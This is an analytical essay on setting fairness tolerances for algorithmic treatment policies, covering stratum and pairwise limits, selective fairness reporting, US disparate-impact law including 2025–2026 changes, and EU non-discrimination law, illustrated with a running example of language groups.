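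The cutoff rule of Cui and colleagues passes the test as long as the estimated treatment effects stay fixed, because it ranks people by the same estimates it uses to calculate the reward. As the tolerance loosens, both groups' cutoffs move steadily towards zero. If the estimates are wrong, the policy treats the wrong people, but loosening the tolerance doesn't change a person's decision and then change it back. Their estimation procedure, as printed, can do this because it mishandles limits that don't bind. An English speaker in stratum B who would gain 0.3 points is refused at a tolerance of 0, treated at 0.15 and refused again at 0.25.

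#### What several tolerances add

If each stratum has its own tolerance and the strata don't compete for places, a change in A has no effect in B. Applicants can still easily predict how a change will affect them, because they have to follow only their own stratum's tolerance. The whole list is harder to describe, since the agency may loosen one tolerance and tighten another. For example, moving from 0.15 in both strata to 0.25 in A and 0.05 in B helps some English speakers in A and harms some in B, so the new list isn't simply looser or stricter.

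Tolerances between pairs of groups are much worse. Suppose, again with the three language groups in stratum A, that the agency keeps the limit between English and Spanish speakers at 0.40 and loosens the other two limits one at a time.

| Tolerance, English–Vietnamese | Tolerance, Vietnamese–Spanish | Shares treated (English, Vietnamese, Spanish) | Vietnamese speaker who would gain 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
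| 0.10 | 0.10 | 60%, 50%, 40% | Treated |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 70%, 45%, 35% | Refused |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 70%, 50%, 30% | Treated |

At first, the limit relative to English speakers pushes the Vietnamese share up and the limit relative to Spanish speakers pushes it down, so the two effects cancel. Loosening the first limit leaves only the downward push, and then loosening the second removes that as well.

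No method of estimation would fix this, because the agency in the example knows every treatment effect exactly. Using a reference group doesn't help either. Suppose Spanish and Vietnamese speakers each start with a tolerance of 0.10, measured against English speakers. Loosening the Spanish speakers' tolerance to 0.40 raises the Vietnamese share from 50% to 55%, and then loosening the Vietnamese speakers' tolerance to 0.20 brings it back to 50%. With a single tolerance for all pairs, the Vietnamese share is 50% throughout.

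The same linkage appears in Salem and colleagues' algorithm for many groups. When a limit stops a group from moving alone, the algorithm joins it to the group on the other side of the limit, and the two move together at a fixed distance. An applicant could not predict anything without knowing which groups are currently joined. An agency that wants both separate tolerances and predictable decisions should therefore vary the tolerance by stratum and use the same one for all pairs of groups within a stratum.

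### Checking limits that came after the data

Suppose the agency does nothing to reduce its gaps of 0.40 for A and 0.20 for B. It measures them, then publishes the same numbers as its tolerances. An auditor finds that the agency meets both limits.

The agency could also fit a uniform tolerance to the data, but it would have to be 0.40 for every stratum, and people would question it. In a list of fifty fitted tolerances, most may be small, and the few large ones will look like deliberate exceptions. An agency can also take a uniform tolerance from custom instead of from its own results. Luo and colleagues report two customary limits, a ratio of at least 80% between groups' rates and a difference of at most 10%, but there is no comparable custom for a list of fifty tolerances.

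Researchers also choose tolerances after seeing data. Guo and colleagues based theirs on the gaps that appeared without a limit. In a dataset on incomes, they used 0.07 for gender, where the gap was about 0.16, and 0.05 for race, where it was about 0.08. This is sensible because an experiment needs limits that bind. They also suggest setting the tolerance equal to the gap under past decisions. That stops a new policy from widening the gap, but an agency that did this in every stratum would accept all the inequality it started with.

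#### Research on selective reporting

*Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) compares selective fairness reports to p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and publish the one that gives a significant result. The paper describes how a company can add or drop sensitive attributes until one measure gives the result it wants, or keep the attribute and search for a convenient measure. Fitting tolerances after seeing the results exploits the same freedom, though the paper is not about tolerances.

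They demonstrated both versions on a survey of medical spending, with a model that predicts how much healthcare people use. For race, 4 of 12 fairness measures indicated bias against white people and 8 indicated bias against black people. One measure, the difference in how often the model correctly identified high users, was 12.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 23.8. After a correction for testing all 134 yes-or-no attributes in the data, the interval included zero.

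Correcting for multiple tests is standard protection against false alarms, but here it helps an agency that doesn't want to find a gap. The agency could test a hundred irrelevant attributes, which would widen every interval, and then report no significant gap. Testing a long list of subgroups would have the same effect.

Meding and Hagendorff recommend that analysts choose attributes and measures before they look at the data, justify them, and ideally register the plan with a neutral party. For tolerances, that would mean publishing the list before anyone measures the gaps. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) proposes reporting the fairness results for every reasonable combination of choices, which also works after the gaps have been measured. In a case study on predicting public health insurance coverage, changing only the evaluation choices gave the same model vastly different scores. An agency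 could report how its policy fares under a range of tolerance lists, so that readers can see whether the policy passes only under the agency's own list.

A company can also publish two limits. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing firm ManpowerGroup, present every result in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* under a strict research threshold and a relaxed one for executives and lawyers. They label the relaxed threshold openly, which is better than replacing one with the other. But the same hiring system can still fail for one audience and pass for another, and the people with the power to change it see the easier test.

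### Publishing the rule instead of the list

Defenders of separate tolerances can reply that people don't need to inspect fifty numbers if one published rule generates them all. Such a rule does limit manipulation. An agency that picks one of four rules and one of ten settings has 40 possible lists, compared with 10⁵⁰ if it picks each of the fifty tolerances freely from ten values.

Whether people can recalculate the tolerances depends on what goes into the rule that sets them. Anyone with population figures can recalculate tolerances that depend on a subgroup's size. If the tolerances depend on how much each limit reduces the reward, people need the agency's estimates of treatment effects, which few applicants could use even if the agency released them.

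Such rules also weaken the check, because the tolerances change with the data. An agency that publishes only a multiplier of 0.3 complies no matter how wide the gap in A becomes.

The agency can fix this by calculating the tolerances from one year's records, publishing them, and applying them to the next year's decisions. A's tolerance would then stay at 0.25 even if the gap grew, so the agency could fail to meet it. The agency should publish the list along with the rule, because an applicant wants to know the limit in one stratum and shouldn't have to derive it.

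When a policy is updated every year, people need to know which decisions they may compare. Salem and colleagues propose that each group's treatment should satisfy the limits when compared with anything that any group has received up to that day. People could then check the promise using existing records, and later improvements for others wouldn't count as a breach. A group's tolerance against its own past is zero, so its treatment can never get worse. In the running example, this would freeze the tolerances, so the agency would have to set them correctly at the start. Loosening a binding tolerance lowers the Spanish speakers' share, and tightening it lowers the English speakers' share.

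## Whether unequal tolerances can be justified

In the running example, at an average gap of 0.15, the tolerances that earn the most reward are 0.25 in stratum A and 0.05 in stratum B. A Spanish speaker in A could fairly ask why the agency allows a gap there five times as wide as in B. These tolerances do earn more reward than equal ones with the same average, but that may not be a good enough reason.

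### Equal limits or equal weight

The argument for a uniform tolerance is that everyone has the same claim to protection from unequal treatment. If that claim is a right, it doesn't shrink where it is harder to honour, just as a defendant doesn't lose the right to a trial because the trial would be long. Setting a looser limit in A also signals to Spanish speakers there, who were already the furthest behind, that their disadvantage counts for less.

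The argument for separate tolerances is that gaps of the same size can differ in how much harm they do, what causes them, and how much benefit is lost by closing them. A 15-point gap in access to emergency care does more harm than a 15-point gap in access to museum discounts. One gap may come from a real difference in who benefits, and another from biased records. Closing a gap may also take a lot of benefit away from people in one stratum and very little from people in another.

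Supporters of a uniform tolerance and supporters of the reward-maximising split can both say that they treat people equally. A uniform tolerance makes the gaps equal. Under the reward-maximising split, English speakers with the same expected gain get the same decision whether they are in A or B.

The uniform tolerance also implies a judgement about harm. Under it, the last percentage-point reduction in inequality lowers reward five times as much in A as in B, which makes sense only if a point of inequality does five times as much harm in A. That may be true if people in A have nowhere else to go. If a point did three times as much harm in A, the best tolerances at the same total harm would be 0.16 in A and 0.12 in B. A would get the tighter limit only if a point did more than five times as much harm there.

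An agency that chose a tolerance of 0.15 over exact parity has already weighed equality against reward, unless it believes that gaps below 0.15 wrong nobody. This weakens the defense of a uniform tolerance on the grounds that rights should not be weighed against reward.

A uniform tolerance isn't neutral between groups either. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, propose minimising errors while keeping groups' false negative rates within a small tolerance of each other. They then object to their own proposal because the designer usually knows which group will end up behind. If a lender wrongly refuses black applicants more often than white ones, a tolerance of 5 percentage points lets it continue doing so. If the lender instead sets the wrongful refusal rate for black applicants 5 points below the rate for white applicants, it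 is practising race-based affirmative action, which brings legal trouble. In the running example, English speakers likewise take up the whole tolerance in both strata.

(Their printed formula needs a repair before anyone uses it. It counts only false negatives, so a model that labelled everyone positive would score perfectly.)

### A tighter limit for the people most harmed

Suppose the agency reverses the order and sets tolerances of 0.10 in A and 0.20 in B. The average gap is still 0.15, but the loss is 0.045 points per person, twice that of the reward-maximising split. On the recorded outcomes, even the Spanish speakers in A gain less from the service, an average of 0.27 points compared with 0.34 under the reward-maximising split, because the tighter tolerance brings in more people whom the service harms.

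This objection assumes that the records are right. Suppose instead that biased staff score outcomes in A, so the records understate the benefit to Spanish speakers there by 3.2 points. The two language groups in A then gain equally, and the whole gap of 0.40 comes from the scoring. The table compares each policy with the best one the agency could choose if it knew the true effects.

| Policy | Tolerances (A, B) | Loss if the records are right | Loss if the records in A are biased |
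|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising split | 0.25, 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.1225 |
| Uniform tolerance | 0.15, 0.15 | 0.0325 | 0.0925 |
| Tighter limit in A | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.0450 | 0.0850 |

The bias reverses the ranking. If the records understate the benefit by more than 0.8 points, only a quarter of the recorded difference between the groups, the uniform tolerance does better than the split. If they understate it by more than 2 points, the tighter limit in A is the best of the three.

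So the choice depends heavily on how far the agency trusts its outcome data. The agency can't tell from the data alone whether they are reliable, so it needs outside evidence. For example, it could ask staff who don't know the patients' languages to score a sample of the records again.

If the agency values equal access for its own sake, then even with better records it has to decide how much measured benefit to give up for equal access, and whether that amount should vary across strata.

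### Four grounds for a looser limit

The strongest justification for unequal tolerances is a legitimate difference in need. This can be tested by adapting the criterion of Menghani and colleagues, which allows a difference in false positive rates up to a constant times the difference in risk. Suppose the agency allows a gap of up to half the difference between the groups in the share who would benefit. That difference is 0.40 in A and 0.20 in B, so the tolerances are 0.20 and 0.10. Need therefore supports a limit in A twice as loose as in B. The rest of the fivefold difference comes from the aim of losing as little reward as possible, and dropping that aim reduces the agency's reward by only 0.0025 points per person.

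Choosing the constant still requires a moral judgement. In tests by Menghani and colleagues, intermediate constants were best at finding unfairly treated subgroups, but that doesn't make any particular value right for a public service. They also estimate risk separately from the tool they are auditing, so the tool's own estimates can't be used to justify its unequal treatment. An agency should estimate need separately too, though an estimate from the same biased records would have the same bias.

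A large welfare loss from narrowing a gap is a weaker reason to loosen the limit, and it matters who bears the loss and who caused it. If narrowing the gap means refusing people who would gain a lot, those people have a real complaint. But suppose the service works badly for Spanish speakers in A because the agency never hired interpreters there. That neglect lowers their treatment effects, widens the gap and raises the multiplier, so a looser limit would reward the neglect. If the agency needs a looser limit while it hires interpreters, it should set an end date.

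A subgroup's small size is a reason for caution in declaring a violation, but it doesn't justify a larger tolerance. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) takes the tolerance as given and offers one procedure that limits false findings of a violation and another that limits missed violations. An agency can therefore keep the same tolerance for a subgroup of 70 people as for one of 7,000 and require more evidence before it declares a violation. A larger tolerance would permit the gap even when there was enough evidence to establish it.

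The number of subgroups is also a problem. Wu and colleagues count 6 options for religion, 7 for race, 20 for country of origin and 3 for sexual orientation in a typical survey, which makes 2,520 combinations. Setting limits on all of them may leave no workable policy, but Wu and colleagues see no good moral reason to protect each attribute separately and ignore the combinations. It isn't clear where to stop, and an agency that leaves a combination off its list in effect gives it a tolerance of 1.

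Convenience does not justify unequal tolerances, whether an agency would rather not change its software or picks tolerances to match the gaps it already has.

### The four-fifths rule and the ban on separate cutoffs

US employment law has long contained a uniform tolerance. Four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Under section 4D, the agencies generally regard a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group that is below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference can also count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

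Suppose the two language groups were ethnic groups and an employer chose trainees by the rules in the running example. Both the uniform tolerance of 0.15 and the reward-maximising split select 57.5% of one group and 42.5% of the other overall. The ratio of these rates is 74%, below the 80% threshold. To meet the threshold while selecting half of all applicants, the employer would have to keep the gap between the two rates to about 11 percentage points.

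Falling short doesn't prove a violation. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, has a three-step test:

1. The person suing shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, meaning that it falls more heavily on one group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses an alternative with less impact.

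Cui and colleagues overstate the law when they call demographic parity a legal requirement of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VII of the act expressly does not require preferential treatment to correct a statistical imbalance, and the four-fifths rule allows some difference in selection rates.

A ban that Congress added in 1991 is a more serious problem for their method. Under 42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2(l), employers may not adjust scores or use different cutoffs on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The fair rule of Cui and colleagues depends on a separate cutoff for each group. If the groups were races and the scores came from a hiring test, this would be illegal even if the tolerance were the same for every group. It is less clear whether a model's prediction of how much someone would gain from training counts as a test result.

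*Stretching Human Laws* (2022) proposes getting around the ban by letting a model use race during training but not during deployment. Everyone would then face the same rule, but the agency in the running example could no longer give the two groups separate cutoffs. It would have to narrow the gap through other characteristics and would probably lose more reward.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules, but the statute is unchanged. Executive Order 14281, issued in 2025, rejected much of disparate-impact liability. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed this liability from its own Title VI regulations. Title VI covers programmes that receive federal money, and it matters more than Title VII for a public agency like the one in the running example.

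The biggest change for employers came on June 9, 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The Office concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions by race. On its reading, an employer need only show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Convenience would then be a legal defence, even though it is the weakest moral ground for a gap.

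The Office also requires any alternative to be equally effective for the employer. Under this standard, a person suing over the gaps in the running example would lose, because narrowing them at all would reduce reward. The evidence can be less clear, as in the Oregon study, where the estimated loss from exact parity was too small to distinguish from noise. But the Office adds that if the cost of an alternative is reasonably debatable, the employer's judgement should stand.

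The opinion binds only the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which requested it, and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Private and state-law claims also survive, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). In its *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026), the National Women's Law Center accuses the Office of ignoring more than fifty years of settled law and what Congress intended in 1991. The Office does rely on a reading of the Supreme Court's decisions that the Court hasn't adopted for Title VII.

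Other agencies have moved in the same direction. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August 2026, arguing that they exceed its authority and in effect make companies decide by race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The EEOC, which enforces Title VII, has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. If the guidelines are withdrawn, the four-fifths rule will lose its official standing with the EEOC, though courts and employers could still use it as a rule of thumb.

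Gaps may also become harder to see. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending a 60-year-old requirement that larger employers report their workers' sex and race (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Without these figures, nobody outside a company can check whether it stays within a tolerance.

### Limits that vary by income and limits that vary by race

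An agency that allows a gap of 0.25 in one income band and 0.05 in another is varying its tolerance by income. Title VII doesn't list income as a protected characteristic, and US courts generally require only a rational reason when a government distinguishes between people by income. The difference between the two tolerances is therefore fairly safe legally on its own.

The cutoffs inside each band are the greater legal risk because they depend on the group, and making the tolerance uniform would not change that. If the groups are races, a public agency has to pass strict scrutiny by showing that its use of race is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. If the groups are defined by language, the legal standard is less certain, because a court may or may not treat language as a proxy for national origin.

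Suppose an agency lets black applicants trail white applicants by 0.25 but lets Asian applicants trail white applicants by only 0.05. The tolerances then classify people by race, as the cutoffs do. Tolerances that gave the stricter protection to a disadvantaged race would face the same scrutiny. In *Ames* (2025), the Supreme Court held that Title VII protects members of majority and minority groups equally. That case concerned intentional discrimination, but the Office of Legal Counsel extends its reasoning to disparate impact.

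Wu and colleagues suggest tying any adjustment to the institution's own history. They think a southern college that excluded black students until the 1970s should have a different model from a historically black college. This is a good moral argument for unequal limits, since it rests on a documented wrong and not on cost. But the example comes from university admissions, where the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious selection in 2023. The Office would allow racial remedies only for specific, identified instances of past illegal discrimination.

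Courts have not settled whether a developer may use race to train a model that does not use it afterwards. *Race-Aware Algorithms* argues that the law restricts particular uses of race but does not forbid all awareness of it. The Office takes a stricter view and counts even a neutral rule as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. It bases this partly on a dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a school admissions case, so this point is also unsettled.

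### Conditional parity in European law

Cui and colleagues describe conditional parity as consistent with the principles of EU non-discrimination law, citing *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021). That paper argues that EU law aims at substantive equality, which means changing the conditions that hold groups back as well as treating like cases alike. It divides fairness measures into those that preserve existing bias and those that can change it. Anyone who uses a bias-preserving measure may have to justify the result, because it can amount to indirect discrimination. On this view, setting a looser tolerance where the recorded gap is widest is suspect.

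*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), by the same three authors, had proposed a related measure, conditional demographic disparity. A group faces this disparity if, among people with the same legitimate characteristics, it makes up a larger share of those refused than of those accepted. With a uniform tolerance of 0.15, Spanish speakers are 57.5% of the people refused in each stratum and 42.5% of those treated, so the disparity remains. Any gap that disadvantages Spanish speakers leaves some disparity, so only exact parity is certain to remove it.

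But the proposal is for a minimum standard of statistical evidence, which judges would then weigh in context. It doesn't specify how large a disparity can lawfully be, so an agency can't treat a tolerance of 0.15, or any other number, as a safe harbour. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and Tarissan, 2023) makes the general point in its subtitle, that the law "is not a decision tree".

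### Who decides which strata are legitimate

A within-stratum limit does not restrict differences between strata, so whoever chooses the strata decides which inequalities the limit does not cover. Cui and colleagues leave this choice to policymakers.

When the pandemic stopped exams in England in 2020, the regulator Ofqual used an algorithm that predicted grades partly from each school's past results. Wachter and colleagues describe how it capped the marks of strong pupils at schools that had done badly before, which disproportionately affected poorer pupils and those from ethnic minorities. Comparing pupils only with others at the same school would have missed much of this disparity, because the schools were unequal.

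US and European approaches to this question are now opposed. The Office of Legal Counsel presumes that background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores are related to the job. If an employer could use all of them to define strata, few gaps would be left to limit. Wachter and colleagues would instead ask how a feature came to differ between groups before accepting it as a reason to treat the groups differently.

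In the running example, the agency shouldn't make this decision alone, because it gains reward from every feature that counts as legitimate. A legislature or regulator could choose the income bands after hearing from the people in them, and the agency could then calculate the cutoffs. Wu and colleagues would also have the decision maker explain in language the public can understand which definition of fairness it chose and what it gave up. With unequal tolerances, it would have to give the Spanish speakers in A a reason for the 0.25 that they could accept without already agreeing that reward matters most.
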